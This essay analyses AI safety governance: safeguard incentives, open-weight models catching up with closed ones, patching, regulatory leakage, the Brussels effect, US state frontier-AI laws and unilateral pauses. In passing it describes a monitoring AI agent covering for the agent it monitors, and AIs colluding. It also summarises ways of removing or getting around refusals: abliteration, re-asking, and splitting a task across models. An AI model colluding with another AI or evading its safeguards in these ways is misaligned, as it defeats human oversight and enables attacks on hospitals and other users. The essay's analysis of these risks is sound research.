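### Where a low safety cost is not enough

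The condition b > c fails when an actor wants the dangerous capability, because the safety cost includes any capability given up. A company that writes hospital software loses nothing if its model refuses to write ransomware, but a criminal gang loses its reason for using the model. Suppose a sixth developer has a private benefit of 5 but values the forbidden capability at 50. Even if the engineering cost falls to zero, the penalty must exceed 45 to make adoption worthwhile. Christiano mentions related cases, such as users who share the values an unsafe system pursues or trade with somebody who does.

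A developer may also leave a cheap safeguard unused when most of the benefit goes to strangers. In the spillover example at the start, a safeguard cost 10 units and prevented 30 units of harm, of which only 4 would have fallen on the developer. If research cut the cost to 3, the developer would adopt the safeguard without a law, and everyone would be protected. If research cut the cost only to 5, the developer would not adopt it, but its home government would still have good reason to act.

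Developers may also misjudge the danger. In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes each developer by two measures. Its capability frontier is the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far, and its safety range is the most powerful system it can build or deploy safely. Suppose two developers both have a frontier of 7, but one has a safety range of 8 and the other a range of 5. The first developer's caution doesn't make the second safe. Sharing the first developer's methods may raise the second's range, but the second must still know its limit and stop there. Competition makes stopping harder, because each developer worries that the other will gain power or market share.

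In Carlsmith's model, anything that gives a rogue AI fewer opportunities, including security measures outside AI companies, also widens the safety range. A hospital that patches its systems therefore makes every developer's models slightly safer.

### How open-weight models weaken closed safeguards

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer supervise the model, but the model keeps its refusal training. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users can often remove this training.

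One way to remove a model's refusals is abliteration, which finds the internal activity that goes with them and edits the weights to suppress it. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic's researchers used this method on GLM-5.3 and found they could weaken its refusals while it still performed most normal tasks.

Attackers may not even need to edit the weights. AISI got past the occasional refusals of DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, by asking again a few times. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. This comparison calls for caution because Anthropic published it and competes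 with Z.ai, but Irregular also saw no refusals in its 13 attack scenarios.

An attacker who switches to an open model may save money too. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 (the predecessor of GLM-5.3) and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The estimates use advertised prices, so the real costs may differ.

### How long a closed safeguard holds

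Once an open-weight model can do what a closed model refuses to do, the refusal stops only people who can't or won't switch. The lag between closed and open models is therefore a rough estimate of how long the safeguard remains effective.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined many benchmarks into an index of general capability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date when the best model overall was not significantly ahead of it. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. AISI compared open and closed models on cyber tasks and found a lag of 4 to 7 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* describes a later index of cyber ability that gave a similar result for GLM-5.3.

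| Who measured it | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability | 4 months on average, 6 on a stricter test |
| AISI | Separate cyber tasks | 4 months for GLM-5.2, 5 for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| AISI | Long attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
| Barry | Index of cyber ability | 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 |

If a closed model gains a dangerous skill in January, these figures suggest that an open-weight model will have the same skill between May and August. A recent case fits the short end of this range. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. On ExploitBench, a test based on flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari.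 The index of cyber ability, however, puts GLM-5.3 level with closed systems from 6 to 7 months earlier, before Mythos Preview.

Epoch's four-month estimate of the lag may be too short. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't prepare for, and AI companies sometimes keep their best models to themselves. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make the lag nearly eight months. It also warns that some hosting services may run open models poorly, making the gap look larger than it is. Epoch's method favors open models by counting them as having caught up if they win in at least 5% of the statistical resamples. Requiring a higher estimated score instead increases the lag to six months.

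AISI's range is based on two open-weight models and doesn't cover other dangers, such as help with biological weapons. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of these models, so the true lag could be shorter. It also warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Other tests show wide gaps. CAISI, a US government centre for testing AI, scored the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 at 32% on ExploitBench. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports.

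A model's memory can also distort such tests. Irregular found that recalled code had contributed to about 80% of GLM-5.3's successful searches for flaws in open-source code. The model might do worse on software it has never seen.

The trends also disagree, so nobody can extrapolate from them with confidence. Epoch's estimate of the lag averaged three months between 2023 and October 2025 and then grew slightly, while AISI's was 6 to 10 months during most of 2025 and then shrank.

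Four to seven months is therefore a planning estimate for one kind of failure, open models catching up with closed ones. A safeguard can fail sooner if somebody finds a way around it or steals the weights. An open-weight developer can lengthen the window a little by delaying release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the model's weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. Each new closed model starts a new window, so an attacker who depends on open models stays some months behind defenders with access to the best closed ones.

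### What defenders can do in the meantime

Societal adaptation means changing the world outside an AI system so that the system can do less harm. For cyberattacks, this mostly means patching. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, Fasano and colleagues report. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and had access to Mythos Preview, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both better models and better techniques for directing them.

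One company's patch can protect people everywhere. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks, and Mozilla sent the fixes to hundreds of millions of users. Those users had to install the update, but they didn't have to agree to anything.

That last step is a weakness, because any delay between publishing a fix and delivering it helps attackers. Mozilla usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after it ships a fix, partly because some users update slowly. But attackers can work out the flaw from the fix itself. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 used Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim.

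Suppose it takes one month to find a flaw, one month to write the fix and four months for hospitals to install it. These six months fit within a seven-month window but not a four-month one. If AI halves the time it takes to find the flaw, defenders save two weeks. If hospitals install the fix in one month instead of four, defenders save three months and finish within either window. *a year to fix security*, by the software writer jyn, also treats deployment as the remaining hard part. Hospitals are a difficult case because, as a critic of open releases says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, hospitals can't change tactics within a week, as a ransomware gang can.

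Open-weight models also help defenders, especially those without access to restricted systems. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Z.ai claims that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). Releasing a model only to a few trusted partners gives them a head start but leaves out most hospitals and small companies.

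Companies that make DNA to order can protect against some biological misuse by checking who is buying and comparing each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. This screening works whether the customer got help from a closed model, an open model or a textbook. But a customer rejected by one supplier can try another, so screening is close to a weakest-link problem among DNA suppliers.

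Detection limits the damage when prevention fails. A hospital that notices unusual traffic can disconnect an infected machine before the intruder reaches the records, and a health agency that finds a new virus early can contain the outbreak sooner. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so its results don't show how much detection would hinder these models.

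### Safe systems that are unsafe together

Patching and screening are designed for dangers that come from one system or one user. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes three further ways groups of AI agents can cause harm. In miscoordination, agents with compatible goals fail to act together. In conflict, agents with different goals harm one another or bystanders. In collusion, agents cooperate when people need them to act separately, for example when a monitoring agent covers for the agent it monitors.

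Very simple systems can produce such effects. Suppose one shop's pricing program always charges 27% more than a rival, while the rival's program always charges 0.2% less than the first shop. As the programs respond to each other, prices rise by about 27% per round and reach nearly eleven times their starting level after ten rounds. Testing either program against steady prices would not reveal the problem.

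A malicious user can also divide a task among several models. A model that refuses to plan an attack might still explain a piece of software, a second might write a network tool, and a weaker model without safeguards might combine the results. Each safeguarded model receives an ordinary request. Better refusal training would not solve this unless the model could guess the purpose of the whole project, and a model that refused every possible component would be useless to honest programmers.

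Testing groups of agents in advance is difficult because the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty agents form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The agents may also belong to different companies that can't see each other's records.

A local safeguard may fall short of a global solution even if every developer adopts it, because it covers each system separately and not the interactions between them. Some remedies for this don't need the developers' consent. A marketplace can pause trading when prices jump, and a payment service can limit how fast agents move money or require each agent to identify its owner. A platform can adopt such rules without waiting for other platforms, although the rules protect only the platforms that adopt them.

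### Which of Turchin's pairings still look scalable

Turchin and colleagues name five local approaches that seemed in 2019 to lead most safely to a global solution.

The first is Comprehensive AI Services, the researcher Eric Drexler's proposal to build superhuman ability out of many narrow tools that have no goals of their own. The tools could then support worldwide surveillance and an "AI police" that stops rogue systems. Turchin and colleagues cite the writer Gwern's objection that tools become more efficient when they act as agents. OpenAI's Medicare agent is some evidence that the market is moving toward agents, as Gwern's argument implies. The surveillance would also need an authority that governments haven't created.

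The survey's second candidate is digital copies of human minds. The survey describes this technology as far off, if it is possible at all, so we can set it aside for now.

Their third is the self-improving organisation, where people and AI improve the organisation as they work together. Mozilla's bug hunt is a modest example. Companies will copy this way of working without a treaty because it is profitable, but it also makes careless and malicious organisations more productive, so it spreads capability more reliably than safety.

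The fourth candidate is "robotic mind-bricks", ready-made AIs with limited abilities and built-in safeguards, cheap enough that few people would need to build their own. Like Christiano's approach, this would make the safe option competitive. The idea looks weak at 2026 prices, when DeepSeek V4-Pro could run a long simulated attack for little more than a dollar. Users could remove the safeguards if the product had open weights. A closed version would have to compete with open models that are already very cheap, and it still wouldn't attract anyone who wanted the forbidden abilities.

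Most of these plans end with many AIs policing one another, but those AIs could share blind spots or collude. Turchin and colleagues add that a dangerous AI might act locally and kill everybody before the others could respond. They also cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's finding that having more competing teams raises the overall risk.

The fifth candidate, AI safety as a service, looks the most scalable because a hospital will pay for protection against intruders without a treaty requiring it, and a supplier can sell the same product in every country. This works best for fixes that protect the buyer. A criminal has no reason to buy a model that refuses to help him, so refusal training still depends on the developer's willingness or on a law.

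## What happens when one jurisdiction sets stricter rules

A government can require a safeguard that a developer wouldn't adopt voluntarily, but only from companies under its jurisdiction. Those companies may follow the rule in that market alone or everywhere they sell. They may also move the regulated work abroad or leave the market. Other governments may copy the rule, or relax their own to attract business. A strict local rule can therefore protect many more people than lawmakers intended, or very few.

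### The game between a government and a company

*AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) treats regulation as a game in the economist's sense, where each side considers how the other will respond before choosing its move.

The government moves first by deciding whether to regulate. It may leave a technology alone because it sees little harm, or because it expects the burden of enforcement to outweigh the benefits. If it regulates, it usually starts with conduct inside its own borders, where it has police powers and staff who know the industry.

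The company then either complies or evades the rules by moving the regulated activity to a country with laxer ones, hoping to still serve customers in the first country. This is difficult for a carmaker, because customs officers can seize cars at the border, but much easier for an online service. For example, Google scanned the books for Google Books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence in copyright law. European copyright law didn't apply to the scanning, although Europeans could use the finished service.

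A government whose rules are being evaded can tolerate the evasion, spend more on enforcement, or extend its law to conduct abroad. American and European competition authorities now prosecute price-fixing agreements made anywhere if they raise prices at home. After a court ruled that Microsoft didn't have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe, the US Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, which requires US companies to hand over data under a warrant wherever they store it.

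Finally, the company decides whether to stay or leave. Suppose it earns 100 units in a country, complying would cost 30, and evading the rules by moving the regulated work abroad would cost 10. The company evades, because it then keeps 90 units instead of 70. If the government extends its law abroad and the expected penalty for evasion is 30, the company would keep only 60 units by evading, so it complies. If compliance costs 120 and the government can block evasion completely, the company leaves, because staying would lose it 20 units.

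Within one country, the outcome can therefore be no regulation, compliance, withdrawal, or a mixture in which some companies comply and others successfully evade the rules. Lancieri and colleagues consider evasion "relatively rare", even for digital goods. They think this is partly because companies know that governments can escalate.

### Four worldwide outcomes

In the worldwide version of the game, companies can influence governments, and governments compete with one another. A company that moves can share its gains with the new host country through jobs and exports, which gives the host a reason to keep its rules lax. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Ireland, whose low taxes and light regulation attracted technology companies while other EU countries bore part of the cost. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched some of Ireland's incentives. Governments can instead write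 local rules that keep foreign products out.

If several countries apply their laws abroad, companies face overlapping and sometimes conflicting duties. They must pay lawyers to interpret those duties and may have to build separate versions of a product. The outcome depends mainly on how strongly governments disagree and how much companies lose by making separate versions.

| Worldwide outcome | When it arises | Example outside AI |
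|---|---|---|
| **Multiple local regimes** | Separate versions are cheap, and governments tolerate some evasion | Consumer protection, where companies vary their warranties by country |
| **International harmonisation** | Separate versions are costly, and governments can bridge their differences | Cooperation on reviewing company mergers |
| **Brussels effect** | Separate versions are costly and governments can't agree, but none insists on a laxer standard | Apple's switch to USB-C chargers worldwide after an EU rule |
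| **Fragmentation** | Governments insist on their own rules whatever companies lose | Rules on online content, which led Google and Meta to leave China |

Lancieri and colleagues predict that AI regulation will fragment, with occasional bursts of cooperation among friendly countries. They expect neither a Brussels effect nor worldwide harmonisation, because governments increasingly treat AI as a matter of national security.

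The model shows which considerations matter but not how large they are, and the cost of making separate versions of an AI system varies widely. Adding a notice for users in one country costs almost nothing, while training a second AI model on different data could cost as much as training the first. The same law could therefore lead to multiple local regimes for one of its duties and a Brussels effect for another.

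### Leakage and regulatory arbitrage

Leakage is the part of a local rule's effect that is lost because the activity moves or grows elsewhere:

leakage = activity displaced ÷ activity reduced

Suppose a country hosts 100 risky training runs a year, and a strict law cuts the number to 60. If 10 of the 40 lost runs reappear abroad, leakage is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%, and the worldwide total falls by 30. The 10 runs count as leakage whether the original companies moved them or foreign competitors started them to serve the same customers.

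Leakage matters more if the displaced work becomes more dangerous. Suppose stricter rules cut the number of training runs at home from 100 to 60, and some of the other 40 move abroad. Each run at home carries one unit of expected harm, and each run abroad carries two because the host country has weaker rules. If 10 runs move, total expected harm falls from 100 to 80. If 20 move, it stays at 100, so leakage above 50% would make the world less safe.

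That calculation leaves out the runs that remain at home. If the law also halves the harm from each of those 60 runs, they cause 30 units of harm instead of 60. The law then reduces total harm if fewer than 35 of the 40 lost runs move abroad, meaning leakage below 87.5%. A rule that mainly makes work safer can therefore still reduce harm at much higher leakage than one that mainly drives work away.

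Leakage often comes from regulatory arbitrage, which means choosing where to build or sell to avoid stricter rules. The EU's AI Act, a law adopted in 2024 that covers most uses of AI, addresses the simplest form of arbitrage because it can apply to any provider whose system affects the EU market, wherever the provider is based.

The Act's reach abroad still has gaps. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Lancieri and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether that law covers training outside the EU, so companies have a reason to train there. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) classifies ways of avoiding the Act's duties and likewise concludes that its reach abroad doesn't end regulatory arbitrage.

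### Threats and actual moves

Warnings that companies could move to escape strict rules are easier to find than examples of companies that have done so. In United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), rector Tshilidzi Marwala warns of a race to the bottom, in which countries compete by weakening their rules. He writes that developers "might move development" to escape safety audits, but names none that has. In a shorter account of their model, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold mention suggestions that Apple or Meta could leave the EU, but neither company has left.

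Lancieri and colleagues report that Apple and Meta delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. Holding back a product is a much smaller step than leaving Europe, and the AI Act may not have been the cause. Europe also has strict rules on privacy and on the market power of large technology companies, and either could have led to the same complaint.

The third possibility is that companies win weaker rules without relocating. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced models. Lancieri and colleagues say technology companies used the race to innovate as an argument for the veto. The next year the state passed a milder law, SB 53. *California's SB 53*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank, compares the two. The vetoed bill would have required yearly audits by independent assessors and reports of safety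 incidents within 72 hours. SB 53 requires no such audits and allows 15 days for reports. The vetoed bill would also have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing power used for a model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. For a model that used $100 million of computing power, the caps would have been $10 million and $30 million. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

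According to Lancieri and colleagues, European companies similarly used the fear of falling behind to make the AI Act more favourable to them while legislators were still drafting it. In 2024 an expert report for the president of the European Commission criticised the finished Act as too complex and called for its reform.

So far, competition between jurisdictions seems to have affected AI more by weakening laws than by moving developers, which makes its effect hard to measure. If a legislature drops an audit requirement because it fears that companies will leave, no companies move, so leakage is zero, but the safeguard is gone. We also can't be sure that fear was the reason, because some legislators may have concluded that the audits cost too much.

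### Why companies sometimes follow a strict rule everywhere

The Brussels effect, an idea from the legal scholar Anu Bradford, occurs when firms follow one large market's strict rules worldwide because making separate versions would cost more. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, divide it into two decisions. A company first decides whether to stay in the EU market. If it stays, it must build a product that complies with EU law, then decide whether to sell that product elsewhere or make a second version.

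By that point the company has already paid the fixed cost of designing a compliant product. A simplified form of their condition for selling one version everywhere is

R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − D

R₁ is the revenue from selling the compliant version outside the EU, and V₁ is the extra compliance cost of those sales. R₂ and V₂ are the same quantities for a non-compliant version, and D is the cost of maintaining two versions.

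Suppose a company would earn 96 units abroad from the compliant version, with 4 in compliance costs, and 100 from the other version, with none. If maintaining two versions costs 12 units, the company sells the compliant one everywhere, because it nets 92 abroad and the other would net 88. If maintaining two versions costs only 5, the company makes both, because the other version then nets 95 abroad.

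D is largest when compliance requires what Siegmann and Anderljung call "early forking", a change to a fundamental part of the system early in development. A rule that chatbots must tell users they are talking to a machine requires only a line of text, which the developer can easily show only in Europe. But if a rule changes which data the developer may train on, offering two versions may require two training runs.

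Four other conditions make the effect more likely:

- The market must be large, and the same companies must sell inside and outside it. EU rules on chemicals spread because the chemical industry is global, while EU rules on metals didn't because that industry is mostly regional.
- The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere in at least some respect.
- Regulators need the expertise to write workable rules and the ability to enforce them. Otherwise companies may ignore the rules even in Europe.
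- Customers and companies must not react too strongly to higher costs. If European buyers could easily switch to other products, companies would have less reason to stay.

In 2022 Siegmann and Anderljung estimated that the EU had at least 15% of the world AI market, and some estimates were 20% to 22%. But the European Commission expected only 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market to count as "high-risk", the category with the heaviest obligations. If the EU has a fifth of the world market, its high-risk systems make up about 1% to 3% of the world market. Many of these are systems that governments buy for their own use, such as border control tools, which companies are less likely to sell worldwide.

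The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2018 privacy law, is a strong precedent for one jurisdiction's rules reaching users outside it. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a finding that 58% of popular websites gave American users two of the law's main rights, to have their data deleted and to take it elsewhere.

A strict rule can affect users it wasn't meant for when a company can't treat them differently from the rest. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* recounts that in June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone, including Americans. This differs from the usual Brussels effect because users elsewhere lost access to the product instead of getting a safer version.

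### The forecast for the EU AI Act, four years later

The AI Act was still a proposal when Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast in August 2022. They thought companies would probably sell some EU-compliant products worldwide, most likely medical devices, systems for managing workers, and some legal technology and biometric tools. They expected the duties on risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity to spread more readily than simple disclosure duties.

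Nobody can test most of this yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Until then, companies don't have to build the compliant versions they might sell elsewhere. But the delay makes the forecast look less likely, because it shows that the EU is willing to give up some of the strictness the effect depends on.

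The forecast was more accurate about general-purpose models. The original proposal didn't class them as high-risk, but Siegmann and Anderljung expected that legislators might add requirements for them. The final Act includes some. In July 2026 the Commission was still preparing to enforce key provisions, so it is too early to say how much those requirements have changed models sold outside Europe.

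The products that Apple and Meta held back are evidence against a strong Brussels effect, because a company that doesn't sell a product in Europe has no compliant version to sell elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung partly foresaw this, noting that companies might take longer to bring products to the EU and that this could gradually shrink its market.

Siegmann and Anderljung also forecast that other legislatures would copy parts of the Act, and gave four possible reasons. Governments may see EU law as a good blueprint, or encounter it through international standards bodies. Companies that already comply may lobby for similar laws at home, so that their competitors bear the same costs. The EU may also make trade depend on similar rules, although they thought this implausible for AI.

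They thought the US federal government was much less likely than states to copy Europe's rules, and named California as the most plausible entry point. California did pass a law on advanced AI in 2025, but that alone doesn't prove that it copied Europe, since two governments can respond in similar ways to the same problem. There is much clearer evidence that American states copy each other.

So far, events fit Lancieri and colleagues' prediction of no Brussels effect better than Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast of a partial one. But that forecast can't be tested fairly until companies must comply with the high-risk duties and decide how many versions of their products to make.

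### How three states copied one another

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, on condition that the legislature amend it, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The three laws apply to frontier developers and mainly require large developers to publish a frontier safety framework. Developers must also report safety incidents to the state.

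SB 53 defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). That total includes computation used for later modifications. Ten thousand chips running continuously, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, would take about 116 days to reach that threshold. The heaviest duties apply only to developers that also exceed a revenue threshold. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* estimates that only a few companies may now meet both thresholds, though more probably will in the future.

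| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | More than 10²⁶ operations | Nearly the same definition | Nearly the same definition |
| **Published safety framework** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Deadline for incident reports** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury may be imminent |
| **Protection for whistleblowers** | Yes | No | Yes, with confidential reporting channels |
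| **Yearly independent audit** | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| **Other differences** | No territorial limit | Covers only models developed or operated at least partly in New York; exempts universities; developers must disclose their ownership | Cities and counties may not make their own AI rules |

The Illinois deadlines come from Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*, which describes the bill as it stood shortly before the governor signed it.

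New York's law is the clearest case of copying. New York's approach originally differed markedly from California's, but an amendment in early 2026 brought it into line, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The IAPP calls this a "Sacramento Effect", after California's capital. New York kept its shorter reporting deadline but gave up many of its own definitions and duties, so copying made the laws more alike but not always stricter.

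Illinois took the same template and added to it. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, large developers will need a yearly audit from an independent third party. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report. California's governor vetoed a bill that included audits in 2024, two years before Illinois made them law.

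These additions may spread even if no other state copies them. A developer that has to report an incident to Illinois or New York within 72 hours can easily send the same report to California, which allows 15 days. An audit of how a developer manages a model's risks is useful wherever people use that model, and anyone can read the published summary. Illinois could therefore cause a small Brussels effect within the United States, unless developers withdraw from the state to avoid the audits.

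Companies can also benefit when one state copies another's law. Once a company has prepared a safety framework for California, complying with a nearly identical law elsewhere costs little extra, whereas complying with fifty different laws could be expensive. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the common framework as the basis for a de facto national standard, an approach the company calls "reverse federalism". This resembles the lobbying that Siegmann and Anderljung predicted.

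The template may spread further. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the US think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. But the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI and could try to override these laws. Courts may also limit how far a state's law can reach. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* suggests that New York's law may be more likely to survive a constitutional challenge than California's, because it covers only models with a link to New York.

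### How a weak rule can lower safety

Regulation can fail when companies avoid a strict rule, but also when everyone obeys a weak one. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows the second kind of failure using a model of two companies in a supply chain. The generalist builds a general-purpose AI model, and the specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as summarising doctors' notes. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety, or floor, for either company or both.

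In the simplest version, the generalist brings the product to a safety level g, and the specialist then raises it to a final level s. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue equals s. Each company pays for its own safety work, and costs rise faster the more it does. If the companies share revenue equally, their profits are:

generalist: s/2 − g²

specialist: s/2 − (s − g)²

Without regulation, the specialist earns the most by adding 0.25 to whatever safety level it receives from the generalist. The generalist earns the most by supplying 0.25, so final safety is 0.5 and each company earns 0.1875.

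Suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49 and asks nothing of the generalist. The generalist can stop investing in safety, because the specialist must reach the floor even without its help. The generalist's profit rises to 0.245, while the specialist's falls to about 0.005, barely enough to stay in business. Final safety drops from 0.5 to 0.49, even though the specialist complies and nearly doubles its own contribution.

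The generalist couldn't have done this before the law existed. If it had supplied nothing then, the specialist would have stopped at 0.25, and the generalist would have earned only 0.125. The floor now guarantees a reasonably safe product without the generalist's help.

A loss of 0.01 is trivial, but a lower floor can reduce safety by more. With equal revenue shares, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and a floor of 0.38 lowers it by about a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor on the specialist lowers safety whenever both companies receive part of the revenue and costs take this form. A weak floor is one no higher than the level the companies would have reached without it. A higher floor can't reduce the safety of a finished product, but one that is too high may put the specialist out of business.

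Floors on both companies can work much better. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, final safety doubles to 1 and each company's profit rises to 0.25. The companies couldn't reliably achieve this through mutual promises, because once the generalist had supplied 0.5, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75, which would cut the generalist's profit to 0.125. Under the law, each company can invest knowing that the other must do its part. This might explain why some companies ask for regulation.

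Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East that the model is a warning about incentives, not an estimate of any actual law's effect. It assumes that customers recognise safety and pay for it, and that a regulator can measure it on a single scale. If customers can't tell how safe a product is, the generalist has less reason to invest in safety, and so has less effort to withdraw.

### From supply chains to countries

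The model applies directly when a supply chain crosses a border. Suppose an Australian company adapts an American AI model for hospitals. Australia can easily regulate the local company, so it may be tempted to set a minimum safety standard for that company and leave the American developer alone. If the standard is weak, the developer could do less safety work and let the Australian company make up the difference. Because the developer sells to many countries, it would cut back only if enough of its customers faced such standards. That could happen if many governments regulated only the companies they could reach. A country with a large market could avoid the problem by making foreign developers meet a standard before their models go on sale there. The EU AI Act already places duties on both the developers of general-purpose models and the companies that build on those models.

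The three state laws carry less of this risk because they regulate the generalist, rely mostly on disclosure, and set no numerical floor for safety. They have the opposite weakness, because they leave the regulation of companies further down the chain to other laws.

The comparison between two companies and two governments is looser. A small country might leave safety testing to the EU if companies sell the same tested product in both places, much as the generalist leaves the work to the specialist. But governments don't share the revenue from a single product or act in a fixed order, and their safety efforts don't necessarily build on each other. No regulator above them can impose a minimum safety standard on both, so they would have to agree on one themselves.

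The biggest difference is that a developer can leave one jurisdiction and keep selling everywhere else. In the model, if either company drops out, there is no product and both earn nothing, but a developer that withdraws from Illinois loses only its customers there. A single jurisdiction must therefore worry about a floor so high that developers would rather leave than meet it, as well as the main danger for a supply chain, which is a floor so low that one company can relax.

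## Whether one developer or country should hold back alone

Even without a law requiring it, a developer can postpone a training run, limit what its own staff do with a new model, or keep the model from the public. Each of these slows the developer down, and a less careful rival may use the delay to take the lead. A country that slows its own developers runs the same risk with developers abroad.

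### The arguments for and against

In June 2026, Favaro and Clark of Anthropic argued against slowing down alone. According to Coinlive, they wrote that if less cautious developers caught up, everyone might end up less safe. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic would support a pause only if several well-funded frontier developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions.

The first argument for holding back alone is that a developer can prevent some of its own accidents. OpenAI could have prevented the Medicare breach by postponing its test, whatever its competitors did.

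Restraint may also change what competitors do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who say they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company, and most such practices are probably much easier for a rival to adopt than restraint that sets it back by months.

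Amodei admits a tension in the strategy, because a company has more influence over others when it leads but speeds up the whole field by staying ahead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects that Anthropic's example draws rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better practice. Amodei agrees that a company could also set an example from second place, but thinks the effect would be weaker.

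### When a pause lowers the total risk

Suppose a careful company and a less careful rival are both trying to build the first AI of some dangerous new kind. Let q be the rival's chance of arriving first. Let r be the chance that the careful company's system causes a disaster if that company arrives first, and s the same chance for the rival's system. The total risk is then (1 − q)r + qs. If the careful company pauses, q changes to q′ and r to r′. The pause helps if

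(1 − q′)r′ + q′s < (1 − q)r + qs

Suppose the risk is 10% if the company arrives first (r) and 20% if the rival does (s), and the rival has a 30% chance of arriving first (q). The total risk is then 13%. If the company uses the pause to halve its own risk to 5%, the total becomes 5% plus 15% of q′, the rival's new chance of arriving first. The pause therefore lowers the total risk as long as q′ is below about 53%.

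These numbers are illustrative, and the answer changes a lot with the assumptions. Each row below the first changes one of them.

| Assumption | Total risk without the pause | The pause helps while q′ is below |
|---|---|---|
| **Figures above** | 13% | 53% |
| **The company makes no safety progress during the pause (r′ = 10%)** | 13% | 30% |
| **The rival is much more careless (s = 50%)** | 22% | 38% |
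| **The rival responds by cutting its own risk to 15%** | 13% | 80% |
| **The company starts well behind (q = 80%)** | 18% | 87% |

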